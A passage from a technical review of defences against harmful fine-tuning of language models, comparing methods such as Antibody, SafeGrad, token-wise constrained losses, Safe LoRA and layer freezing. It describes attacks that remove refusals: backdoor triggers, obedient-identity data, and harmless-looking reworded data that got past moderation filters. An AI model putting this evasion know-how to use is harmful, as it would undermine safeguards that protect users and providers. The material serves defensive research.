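The preparation stage minimises the sum of three losses. The first is ordinary refusal training. The second measures how much a single simulated step of harmful training would lower the harmful loss. Minimising it makes the harmful loss nearly flat around the model's weights, so harmful examples produce small gradients. The weight on this second loss changes at every step and is just large enough to keep the flattening going as intended. With a fixed weight, this part would be the same as Booster. The third is a refusal-likelihood loss on the weights that the simulated harmful step would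 produce, so the model learns to keep refusing after harmful training has begun to change its weights.

During the customer's run, Antibody scores each example by comparing the probability of the customer's answer yᵢ with that of a generic refusal r:

sᵢ = log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log p(r | xᵢ)

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), with the sum taken over the batch

The update is then θ − α Σᵢ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. In a batch with one harmless and one harmful example, if the model scores the harmless example's answer 2 points above a refusal and the harmful example's answer 2 points below one, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02. Ordinary training would give each example a weight of 0.5.

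The main tests used 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful. On mathematics problems with Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate was 23.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, 5.9% with Lisa and 1.2% with Antibody. Accuracy was 10.9%, 9.2% and 15.1%, respectively. As the share of harmful examples rose from 5% to 25%, Lisa's attack success rate rose from 3.1% to 8.2%, while Antibody's stayed below 1.3%. With Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, Antibody's rate on the same task was below 1%.

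Flattening alone left the attack success rate at 13.0%. Adding the example weights lowered it to 4.4%, and adding the refusal loss during preparation lowered it to 1.2%. The refusal loss worked best at a weight of 0.05. At 0.5, the attack success rate was 1.7% and accuracy was over a point lower. The refusal loss was unreliable without the example weights. When added to Booster, it lowered the attack success rate from 9.1% to 5.3% in runs of 1,000 examples but raised it from 44.5% to 48.5% in runs of 2,500. The researchers reply that they designed it to support the weighting, not to work alone.

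Antibody did worst on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, where its attack success rate was 24.2%, about twice Lisa's 11.4%, although this was a single run. It also weakened at learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and above, which the researchers list as a limitation. A provider can forbid such rates, but customers have a reason to want them, because Zhang and colleagues found that 2 × 10⁻⁴ generally gave better task accuracy than 2 × 10⁻⁵, though it also did much more damage to safety.

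The formula also can't reduce the influence of a batch that is entirely harmful, because each batch's weights always add up to 1. Such batches will be rare when half the data is harmless. But if a customer sent only harmful examples, as Qi and colleagues did in their ten-example attack, the preparation stage would be the only protection left.

### Higher harmful ratios

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) compared all three methods with a method of their own, using newer models and up to 50% harmful data. SafeGrad did much worse than in its original tests. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning on film reviews.

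| | Yi and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B, 5% harmful | Same, 25% harmful | Entesari and Fazlyab, Qwen-3.5-4B, 5% harmful | Same, 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 42.5% | 54.6% |
| Refusals mixed in | 3.1% | 37.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 44.5% | 39.5% | 48.9% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 37.7% | 44.5% |

The Qwen model's rate was 35.0% before this fine-tuning, so SafeGrad prevented about half of the increase when half the training data was harmful. Antibody's preparation stage had lowered the same model's rate to 20.4%. After training on half-harmful data, the rate was 27.3% for film reviews and 24.4% for news, but 51.9% for mathematics.

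The new tests also have problems. Entesari and Fazlyab set Lisa's ρ to 0.01, the value at which Huang and colleagues had seen no benefit, and they set Antibody's refusal weight to 1, twenty times the recommended value. Their safety data consisted of BeaverTails answers labelled safe, which were not necessarily refusals. Training on this data raised Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate from 55.3% to 78.6% before any harmful fine-tuning began, so a defence that preserves the model's behaviour on it has little safety to preserve. The increase fits what Zhang and colleagues saw with random BeaverTails examples.

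The near-constant 4% in SafeGrad's original tests therefore depends on the set-up, and a provider could easily choose safety data or settings that give much weaker protection. But the tests do not show that SafeGrad or Lisa must fail at high harmful ratios.

### Refusing too much, and paying for it

Training on refusals can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues generally found more of these refusals as safety improved. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-weight model trained on refusals, with no customer task, refused 32–36% of plain harmless prompts and 74–84% of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks. Mixing in an equal number of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts lowered those ranges to 14–17% and 30–51%. Safety fell modestly, with the attack success rate on one set of jailbreaks rising from 2.1% to 5.1% under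 one way of choosing the prompts and from 3.1% to 7.9% under another.

Most of a customer's data pairs harmless requests with helpful answers, so it may supply some of this balance, but only for the customer's kind of request. The main tests of Lisa, SafeGrad and Antibody measured usefulness by performance on the customer's task. Such tests would not detect that a model had begun to refuse ordinary questions about medicines or locks, because it could still label film reviews perfectly.

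These defences also use more computing resources on every job. Huang and colleagues measured 8% more time per step for Lisa and did not consider this serious, though they name the extra computation for each request as its main limitation. SafeGrad must run the original model alongside the one in training. Entesari and Fazlyab found that each step took 2.4 times as long as an ordinary one and used 26 GB of memory instead of 15. Yi and colleagues suggest that providers short of computing power replace the KL loss with cross-entropy on refusals. In their test at a harmful ratio of 20%, this roughly halved the computation but raised the attack success rate from 4.4% to 11.7%.

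Antibody's preparation took 5.8 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training, and each customer run then took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26. Its designers argue that the preparation is done only once and that the extra time per run is small. They concede that the time added to every run is a particular concern, and for a provider with thousands of customers, the total would soon exceed the preparation time.

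The refusal loss is an average over the safety prompts, so it can be low even when the model fails badly on some of them. Suppose training leaves the loss unchanged on 95% of the prompts and raises it by 2 on the other 5%. The average rises by only 0.1, but a refusal probability of 0.9 on an affected prompt falls to 0.12. Entesari and Fazlyab prove the general point and propose limiting the share of safety prompts whose loss rises by more than a set amount.

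## Limiting how far fine-tuning may move the model

Refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2025) calls this shallow safety alignment. It explains why so little fine-tuning can remove refusals, and it suggests another kind of online defence. A provider can limit how far the customer's fine-tuning run may move whatever refusals depend on, instead of training on refusals.

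### Refusals a few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which developers had not yet trained to refuse. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. That rate fell to 16.4% when the researchers made the base model begin every reply with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". So a model can look fairly safe after learning only how to begin a refusal, because replies that begin that way seldom go on to help.

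The chat model also had little protection beyond its opening words. When its reply began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the chat and base models was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scorer rarely penalises what would follow one.

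Harmful fine-tuning changes the same opening tokens most because the chat model gives them a very low probability, so the loss and its gradient are largest there. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tests two remedies on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first is further training on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. It needs no control over later fine-tuning, so a publisher of weights could use it too. When the first five tokens of a harmful reply were supplied, this training reduced the rate of harmful replies from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model also lost somewhat less safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data still broke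 its refusals. The second remedy changes the loss function during fine-tuning, and it withstood harmful fine-tuning far better.

### A separate limit for each token

Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to the next token of the customer's answer, and let p₀ be the probability that the original model gave it. Ordinary training lowers −log p. Qi and colleagues replace this, at each position t in the answer, with

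ℓₜ = −(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(p/p₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The number βₜ sets the strength of the limit at that position. To see its effect, write r for log(p/p₀), which is zero when training starts. The derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z), so by the chain rule the derivative of ℓₜ with respect to r is −2σ(−βₜr). Since p₀ never changes, the gradient of r is just the gradient of log p. Therefore

∇ℓₜ = −wₜ∇log p, with wₜ = 2σ(−βₜr) = 2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^βₜ)

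The new loss multiplies each token's ordinary training gradient by a weight. The weight starts at 1, as in ordinary training, and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was originally. If a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1, a strength of 2 reduces its weight to 2/(1 + 100), or about 0.02, which nearly stops training on that token. With a strength of 0.1, the weight is still 2/(1 + 1.26), or about 0.89, so training hardly slows.

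Qi and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to the fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. This keeps the first five tokens of a reply close to the original model's and lets the rest change almost freely. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary loss | Llama-2-7B-Chat, token-wise limit | Gemma-1.1-7B, ordinary loss | Gemma-1.1-7B, token-wise limit |
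|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of an obedient new identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a hidden trigger (tested with the trigger) | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

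The limit reduced performance only slightly on the three harmless tasks. Llama's accuracy in mathematics fell the most, from 41.7% to 37.4%, while Gemma's was about the same with either loss.

The weight wₜ gets small but never reaches zero, so this loss slows the change in the opening tokens without stopping it. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested the same loss on Llama-3.1-8B, training for 20 epochs on data that was 10% harmful. Averaged over four tasks, a moderation model flagged 25.1% of the answers to harmful prompts, compared with 70.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. On film reviews, the rate rose from 21.5% to 33.3% as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 30%. The loss still greatly reduced harmful answers, but it gave much weaker protection than in the original tests. The two sets of tests used different models, judges and data, so they do not show how much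 of the gap comes from longer training.

Lu and colleagues also found that the limit made the model slightly worse at classifying film reviews and news. They suggest this is because the label is a single token, so the whole answer falls within the protected opening. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because accuracy on the two classification tasks fell by only about 1.5 points, while the model's score on AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, where answers are longer, fell from 43.9% to 33.6%.

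Other attacks give more reason for caution about defences that focus on the opening of a reply. *Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) used data that looked entirely harmless and achieved a 92.57% attack success rate on Llama-2-7B, though with no defence in place. *No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning can leave a refusal at the start of a reply and change what follows, which defences that force a safe opening do not prevent. The paper did not test the token-wise loss, but at a strength of 0.1 that loss does little to restrain later tokens, so it is probably vulnerable to the same attack.

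### Setting the limit and letting the penalty adjust

With the token-wise loss, as with a refusal term, the provider chooses a strength and then finds out how much safety the model has lost. Constrained fine-tuning lets the provider choose the permitted loss of safety directly:

minimise L_task(θ) subject to L_safe(θ) − L_safe(θ₀) ≤ ε

Here θ₀ is the original weights and ε is the largest acceptable rise in the safety loss. The usual way to solve such a problem is to fold the limit into the objective. The result is called the Lagrangian:

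L_task(θ) + λ(L_safe(θ) − L_safe(θ₀) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed λ, its gradient is the same as that of a penalty. The difference is that λ now changes during training. A primal-dual method alternates between two updates:

- θ ← θ − α(∇L_task(θ) + λ∇L_safe(θ))
- λ ← max(0, λ + η(L_safe(θ) − L_safe(θ₀) − ε))

The first is an ordinary training step. The second raises λ while the model is over the limit and lowers it while the model is under, at a rate set by η.

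In the earlier model with a single weight w, whose refusal loss is ½(w + 1)², a limit of ε = 0.125 lets w rise from −1 to −0.5. The primal-dual method converges to w = −0.5 with λ = 3, the value the provider previously had to set by hand. The provider doesn't need to know in advance how harmful the customer's data is, because the method adjusts λ during training. If the data makes the harmful gradient nine times as strong, λ rises to 27 and w still converges to −0.5, provided the learning rate is low enough.

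However, λ rises only after the model has exceeded the limit. With the original harmful loss, a learning rate of 0.1 and η = 1, w passes −0.5 on the third step and reaches about −0.03 before λ is large enough to reverse its movement. If the run ended at that point, the provider would have a model well over the limit.

### Limiting how many prompts get worse

A model can also stay within a limit on the average safety loss while failing badly on a few prompts. An average refusal loss has the same problem. For example, a model that refuses 99 prompts with probability 0.99 and one prompt with probability 0.01 has about the same average loss as a model that refuses all 100 with probability 0.95.

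Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint, which limits the share of prompts that get worse. In their main tests, the loss may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of prompts. A rise of 0.1 means the probability of the safe answer falls by about a tenth.

Training can't follow a count of this kind directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives no gradient. They replace the count with a ramp. If Δ is the rise in loss on one prompt, that prompt contributes

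max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0)

The ramp equals 1 when Δ is 0.1 and increases for larger Δ, so it is never less than the prompt's contribution to the true count. If the average ramp over all prompts is at most 0.05, at most 5% of prompts exceed the threshold.

With these settings, however, the ramp simplifies to 10 × max(Δ, 0), and the condition becomes a limit of 0.005 on the average rise. Unlike an ordinary average limit, it doesn't let prompts that improve make up for prompts that get worse. It is also very strict. Over 100 prompts, the rises can total at most 0.5, so a single prompt's refusal probability could fall from 0.99 to 0.60 but not to 0.01. The paper's main comparison doesn't include an ordinary average limit of similar strictness, so the results can't show how much of the benefit comes from treating prompts separately.

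Entesari and Fazlyab also avoid the delay of the primal-dual method. Let g be the average ramp minus 0.05, so that the model is within the limit when g is zero or less. At each step, their method looks for the direction d that is closest to the ordinary task step, −∇L_task, and satisfies

∇g · d ≤ −κg

When g is well below zero, this condition allows g to rise. At g = 0 it allows no rise, and above zero it requires a fall. If the ordinary step already satisfies the condition, the method leaves it alone. Otherwise it subtracts just enough of ∇g to meet the condition exactly. Putting d = −∇L_task − λ∇g into ∇g · d = −κg and solving for λ gives

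λ = (κg − ∇g · ∇L_task) / ‖∇g‖²

The method recalculates λ from scratch at every step, so violations don't have to build up first. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to one divided by the learning rate. In the one-weight example, with the same limit as before and a learning rate of 0.1, w reaches −0.48 on the third step and returns to −0.50 on the fourth.

The model is guaranteed to stay within the limit only if g and its gradient are computed exactly. In practice the method estimates both from ten safety prompts at a time, so a single bad prompt makes up 10% of the sample. The paper suggests a safety margin to allow for this noise.

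The main tests compared the method with seven others on customer data that was half harmful. Vaccine and Booster prepare the model before the customer's fine-tuning run, Safe LoRA repairs it afterwards, and the other four act during the run. The table shows the share of harmful answers for Qwen-3.5-4B, followed by accuracy on the task where the methods differed most.

| | Harmful answers, film reviews | Harmful answers, news | Harmful answers, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics |
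|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the customer's run | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 54.5% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Chance constraint | 34.0% | 34.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.3% | 35.8% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| AsFT | 37.1% | 37.4% | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Lisa | 48.9% | 51.0% | 53.2% | 29.0% |
| SaLoRA | 54.0% | 55.8% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
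| Booster | 66.5% | 67.4% | 71.5% | 42.7% |
| Vaccine | 68.8% | 68.0% | 69.7% | 37.8% |

As intended, the chance constraint kept the model about as safe as it had been before the run. It did the same for the two larger models, although Safe LoRA or AsFT sometimes had a slightly lower rate of harmful answers there. But the constraint can only preserve existing safety. The three models gave harmful answers to 35%, 55% and 79% of the test prompts before the customer's run, and to about as many after it.

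Customers would notice the lower accuracy in mathematics. When half the fine-tuning data was harmful, Qwen-3.5-4B was less than half as accurate with the constraint as with ordinary fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that the fair comparison is with other methods that keep harm at its starting level, and that among those, theirs let the model learn the most. Half-harmful data is also an extreme case. When 5% of the data was harmful, accuracy in mathematics was 39.5% with the constraint and 66.5% without it.

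They also solved the same constrained problem with a primal-dual method. The share of harmful answers was 34.6% on news, compared with 32.4% for the step-by-step correction, 38.0% compared with 30.3% on mathematics, and 31.1% compared with 31.7% on film reviews. The mathematics result is hard to interpret because neither version learned the task. The step-by-step correction doubles the time per training step because it needs a separate gradient for the constraint. The primal-dual method avoids this, so a provider with many customers might reasonably accept its slightly weaker control.

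A more serious problem is that the constraint did not preserve the extra safety of a safer starting model. Entesari and Fazlyab applied it to Qwen-3.5-4B after Antibody's preparation stage had reduced the model's harmful answers to 20.4%. Fine-tuning under the constraint on data that was half harmful raised the rate to between 34.7% and 37.8%, depending on the task. On mathematics, this was still much better than Antibody's own second stage. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that their measure, the loss on a fixed set of safe answers, doesn't fully capture the extra safety. They also hadn't adjusted the threshold for the new starting model, and think it probably needed a tighter one.

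### Restricting the direction of weight changes

A provider can also limit how far the weights themselves move, which removes the need to choose safety prompts. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted a base model's weights from those of the chat model made from it. The difference is the alignment direction, roughly the change that safety training made. They then moved the weights of Llama-2-7B in various directions to see how large a move made the model unsafe. It stayed safe under a move about 13 times as large along the alignment direction as along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. For Gemma-2-9B, the factor was about 67. The paper describes the safe region as a narrow basin, long in the alignment direction and steep-sided in the others.

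AsFT tries to keep training inside the basin. It splits the weight change ΔW into a part along d and a remainder, and it penalises only the remainder:

L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖, where C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

The matrix C picks out the part of the weight change along d. If d pointed along the first of two weights and training had changed them by (3, 2), the penalty would apply to the 2 and not to the 3.

When Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned for news classification, AsFT lowered the share of harmful answers from 21.5% to 4.1%, averaged over fine-tuning sets with 0% to 20% harmful examples. Accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and results were similar for penalty weights from 0.1 to 10. The method needs the base model's weights, which the original developer has but a company hosting someone else's model may not. Yang and colleagues also tried estimating the harmful direction from harmful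 data instead, which lowered the rate from 14.8% to 9.0% in another set of runs.

Whether AsFT works because of the alignment direction is less clear. Yang and colleagues stress that harmful updates are nearly orthogonal to this direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. But a random direction is nearly orthogonal too, with a similarity of 0.0085, as one would expect with so many weights. The penalty therefore falls on almost any update, and AsFT may work mainly by limiting movement in general. As a check, they penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, and harm stayed high. This doesn't settle whether the direction matters, because such a penalty leaves almost every other direction free. Comparing AsFT with an equally strong penalty on all movement would be more informative.

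The later tests by Entesari and Fazlyab fit this reading. AsFT kept harm near its starting level on Qwen-3.5-4B, but accuracy in mathematics fell from 17.0% before training to 13.8% after, which suggests that the penalty kept the model from learning much. But in Yang and colleagues' own tests on mathematics, AsFT was slightly more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, at 26.0% against 23.8%. AsFT was also the slowest of the methods that Entesari and Fazlyab timed, taking 3.7 times as long per step as ordinary training.

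SaLoRA (safety-alignment preserved low-rank adaptation) restricts the direction of weight changes in a different way. As Entesari and Fazlyab describe it, the method computes a safety direction from safe examples and removes it from every gradient, so that training can't move the weights along it. In their tests it offered no visible protection. When half the training data was harmful, its rates were within three points of ordinary fine-tuning on all three models and all three tasks, and its accuracy was about the same. This is a single retest with one group's settings, but the result is what one would expect if harmful training can still move the weights in many other directions.

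### Freezing the layers that carry refusals

A simpler restriction is to find the layers that refusals depend on and freeze them during the customer's run. An earlier method, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning, froze a band of layers in the middle of the network. Its original tests used ordinary instructions and data with hidden triggers. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with openly harmful examples.

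To find which layers to freeze, Lee and colleagues ran an attacked model and the original on the same text, and overwrote the attacked model's internal state with the original's at a single layer each time. Overwriting an early layer changed little, but from a certain depth onwards it restored the refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first 18 of 32 layers covered that depth. Lee and colleagues froze them, so that training could change only the layers above, and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. The model then refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% before the attack. On five other models, each frozen up to its own depth, the figure was at most 4%. Freezing the bands of layers that the earlier method's designers had published did little better, with refusal rates between 0% and 19% on four models.

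When Lee and colleagues repeated the overwriting test on the attacked Llama model, the depth at which refusals returned had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Training had suppressed refusals differently, by changing layers that normally don't need to change. The first test had correctly located where one attack suppressed refusals, but it could not identify layers that every attack must change.

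Freezing the layers worked slightly better than the refusal rates suggest. A moderation model rated fewer replies unsafe when the layers were frozen, and for the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 the share fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Many of these replies contained a legal or ethical warning but did not refuse. Freezing also worked well against small amounts of harmful data. On Llama, it kept refusals near their normal level with ten harmful examples but not with 25. When five of a customer's 100 examples were harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned the customer's task. At 15 in 100, it refused 8% to 14%. Freezing could therefore help a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but an attacker would include more of them.

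### Limiting the output instead of the weights

Lu and colleagues argue that restrictions on a model's internals fail because a large model has far more weights than it needs. Many different combinations of weights produce the same behaviour, so if a defence blocks one route to harmful behaviour, training can take another.

Limiting how far the weights may move is the principle behind Lisa's pull towards earlier weights. In one test of such limits, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on harmful examples with a penalty on distance from its original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance hardly changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. This is possible because a limit on distance doesn't determine where the weights end up. In a model with two weights that starts at (0, 0), for example, the points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are equally far from the start but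 may behave quite differently. A tight enough limit would stop harmful training, but it would also stop other training. Learning to classify film reviews moved the weights by more than 2, so any limit that allowed that task would also have allowed this attack.

Limiting how much the model's internal activations may change failed in much the same way. The share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59% while the average change in activations stayed nearly constant. Lu and colleagues then ran harmful training eight times, each time restricting it to a different small, randomly chosen part of the space of possible weight changes. The resulting weight changes were almost orthogonal to one another, yet every run ended with more than 65% harmful answers. A defence that blocks a few known harmful directions, as SaLoRA and similar methods try to do, would still allow most of these weight changes.

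The argument applies less directly to the token-wise loss and the chance constraint, because both measure what the model outputs. If training makes refusals less likely on the provider's safety prompts, the safety loss goes up no matter which weights changed. These methods fail instead on prompts unlike the provider's and on tokens that the limit barely covers.

Lu and colleagues' own remedy also acts close to the output. To choose the next token, a model takes its final hidden state h, a list of numbers computed by its last layer, and gives each token t a score h · wₜ, where wₜ is a fixed list of numbers for that token. However training has rearranged the earlier layers, a token can become likely only if h points towards it. The provider picks a few harmful prompts as anchors and records the original model's h at the end of each one. During fine-tuning, it adds the penalty

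L_safe = the average over the anchors of ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

to the task loss, with a weight of 50.

With eight anchors and 10% harmful data, an average of 5.7% of answers across four tasks were harmful, compared with 25.1% for the token-wise loss, 52.5% for Lisa and 70.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Average accuracy matched that of ordinary fine-tuning. The harmful-answer rate was still only 7.3% when 30% of the film-review data was harmful, and the defence still worked after 50 epochs. Training with eight anchors took only 7% longer.

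The penalty's effect depended heavily on the layer where it was applied. When Lu and colleagues applied it at layer 2 of 32, 76.8% of answers were harmful, and at layer 30, 55.9% still were. The figure fell to 5.8% only at the last layer. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding on frozen layers that training can undo the protection as long as it can change some layers above the protected point.

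Surprisingly, a single anchor reduced the rate from 67.8% to about 6%. To explain this, Lu and colleagues measured how far the final hidden states of other prompts were from that of one anchor, a question about making a bomb. The average squared distance was 2.5 for harmful prompts and 6.8 for harmless ones. Keeping the anchor's hidden state in place therefore seems to keep those of nearby prompts in place too. But the harmless prompts were film reviews, which differ from harmful requests in almost every way. A customer's ordinary questions about poisons or locks may be much closer to the anchor, and the experiments do not show whether the penalty changes how the model answers them.

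The penalty also has the weakness this line of work began with, because it directly protects only the start of a refusal. It holds in place the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which determines the first token of the reply, but the model computes new hidden states for every token after that. The rest of the refusal usually follows, because refusals are shallow. But Kazdan and colleagues' attack breaks the link between a refusal and what comes after it, and Lu and colleagues tested their defence only on openly harmful examples and hidden triggers. A provider could also try anchoring hidden states further into the refusal, but this would take more computation and constrain the model more.

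## Screening the data and repairing the model after training

The online defences described so far all change the training run. Some companies can't do that because their customers write the loss function, and others may not want to pay for extra computation at every step. Both kinds of company can still inspect the data before training and edit the weights afterwards.

### Filtering examples one at a time

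The usual filter is a moderation model that checks each training example for a harmful question or answer. It can remove openly harmful examples, including those a customer collects by accident. It is much less effective against a customer who is trying to evade it. In 2023, for example, Qi and colleagues' ten conversations giving the model a new, obedient identity passed OpenAI's filter.

The UK AI Security Institute paper *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) argues that better filters of this kind would not solve the problem. The researchers showed that harmless-looking data can teach a model harmful behaviour, and they got such data past the detection systems on OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

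Filtering is limited because a filter checks each example separately, while training updates the weights using the combined gradients of all the examples. A set of examples can therefore teach the model something that no single example contains. If each example could have come from an honest customer, a filter strict enough to reject these examples would also reject honest customers' data.

### Harmless answers that weaken refusals

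In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain one way harmless data can do this. They took ordinary instructions with harmless answers and reworded only the instructions, so that the model was more likely to refuse them. Training on these pairs teaches the model to answer where it would have refused, as training on harmful examples does. They found that this change carries over to harmful requests even when the model learns it from harmless ones.

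Llama Guard, a moderation model, flagged none of the reworded data. A judge model rated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful prompts from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The average was 1.13 after training on ordinary instructions, 2.82 after training on the reworded data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

To check that the refusals were responsible, Wang and colleagues built four datasets from the same 100 examples, with identical answers but different instructions. Before training, the model refused the instructions 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. After training, the harm ratings were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively, compared with 1.00 for the original instructions. Each figure comes from a single run, but nothing else that varied easily explains the steady rise.

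However, a high initial refusal rate isn't enough for training to greatly weaken the model's refusals of harmful prompts. In another test, the researchers added the same alarming words to harmless instructions, either in a predictable place or scattered. The model initially refused more than 90% of both sets. After training, it failed to refuse 5% of harmful prompts when the words had been in a predictable place and 69% when they had been scattered. The model could learn to ignore the words where they always appeared and otherwise keep refusing as before.

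In a dataset of 1,000 examples, most of the damage appeared only when more than 70% were reworded. A few wrongly refused questions in a customer's data are therefore unlikely to do much harm. But adding up to 2,000 ordinary examples to 1,000 reworded ones usually left the model answering at least 79% of harmful prompts, so diluting the data isn't a reliable remedy.

These results suggest that a provider could instead filter data by running the original model on the customer's prompts and counting how many it refuses. The reworded dataset would stand out, with 34% of its prompts refused, compared with 2% for a set of ordinary instructions that earlier work had identified as damaging to safety. But some honest customers fine-tune a model because it refuses too much. A toxicology laboratory might submit many questions that the model wrongly refuses, each with a proper answer, and this filter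 would flag them all.

A provider can also examine the whole fine-tuning job. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives an AI agent the dataset, the original model and the tuned model, and lets it use the data to design tests for that job. The agent can catch attacks that hide harmful content in a cipher, which a filter reading single examples would miss. It detected 50% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless jobs. At those rates, if 20 of a provider's 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones.

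### Safe LoRA: keeping the part of the update that looks safe

If harmful training gets past the filters, the provider ends up with weights θ₀ + Δ, where θ₀ is the original weights and Δ is the change from training. Part of Δ improves the model at the customer's task, and part of it weakens refusals. An online defence can compute separate gradients for the task and for safety at every step, but a repair has to separate the two effects from their sum.

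Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, do this with the alignment direction that AsFT later used during training. For each layer that LoRA has changed, the method

- takes the alignment direction (chat weights minus base weights) as a matrix V
- computes C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which keeps mainly the directions that safety training changed most
- multiplies the layer's update ΔW by C and measures the cosine similarity between CΔW and ΔW
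- replaces ΔW with CΔW if the similarity is below a threshold τ

Suppose a layer's update is two numbers and V is (1, 0), so C keeps the first number and sets the second to zero. C projects an update of (3, 2) to (3, 0). The similarity between the two is 0.83, which is above a threshold of 0.35, so the method keeps the original update. An update of (1, 4) has a similarity of 0.24 to its projection, (1, 0), so the method replaces the update with the projection.

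Safe LoRA needs only the base and chat weights, without any data or training. Computing C takes less than a hundredth of a second on a modern processor. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 conversation summaries and 100 harmful examples, the method lowered the attack success rate from 45.5% to 8.8% by changing about 11% of the layers. The quality of the summaries hardly changed. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method had to change about 35% of the layers, and the rate fell only from 20.6% to 10.3%. These rates count any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but GPT-4's ratings of harmfulness also fell on both models.

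Later tests disagree about how well Safe LoRA works. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied it to three chat models trained on mathematics with 10% harmful data. It did not reduce harmful answers to harmful prompts, which averaged 44.5% with Safe LoRA and 43.5% without it. In Entesari and Fazlyab's tests, Safe LoRA held harmful answers near their starting level when the model was trained on film reviews, whether 5% or 50% of the data was harmful. But when the model was trained on mathematics, it lost almost everything it had learned.

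The threshold may explain the difference. If it is too low, the method changes almost no layers, and if it is too high, it undoes most of the training. *SafeMERGE* (2025) had to tune the threshold for each model, trying values from 0.1 to 1.0.

There may also be no threshold that removes only the harm. Researchers dispute the premise behind Safe LoRA, as Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeTune*, a software library for measuring and repairing this kind of damage. They cite *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), which found that simple directions in the weights cannot separate changes that affect safety from changes that affect ability.

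### Antidote: deleting weights

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, delete weights instead of projecting them. (A method for hardening weights before release has almost the same name, AntiDote, but is unrelated.) After fine-tuning, the provider runs the model on a set of harmful questions and answers and gives each weight the score

|weight| × size of the input that the weight multiplies

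averaged over the examples. A weight of 0.5 with an input of size 2 scores 1, while a weight of 2 with an input of size 0.1 scores only 0.2. Antidote then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, on the assumption that they contribute most to harmful answers.

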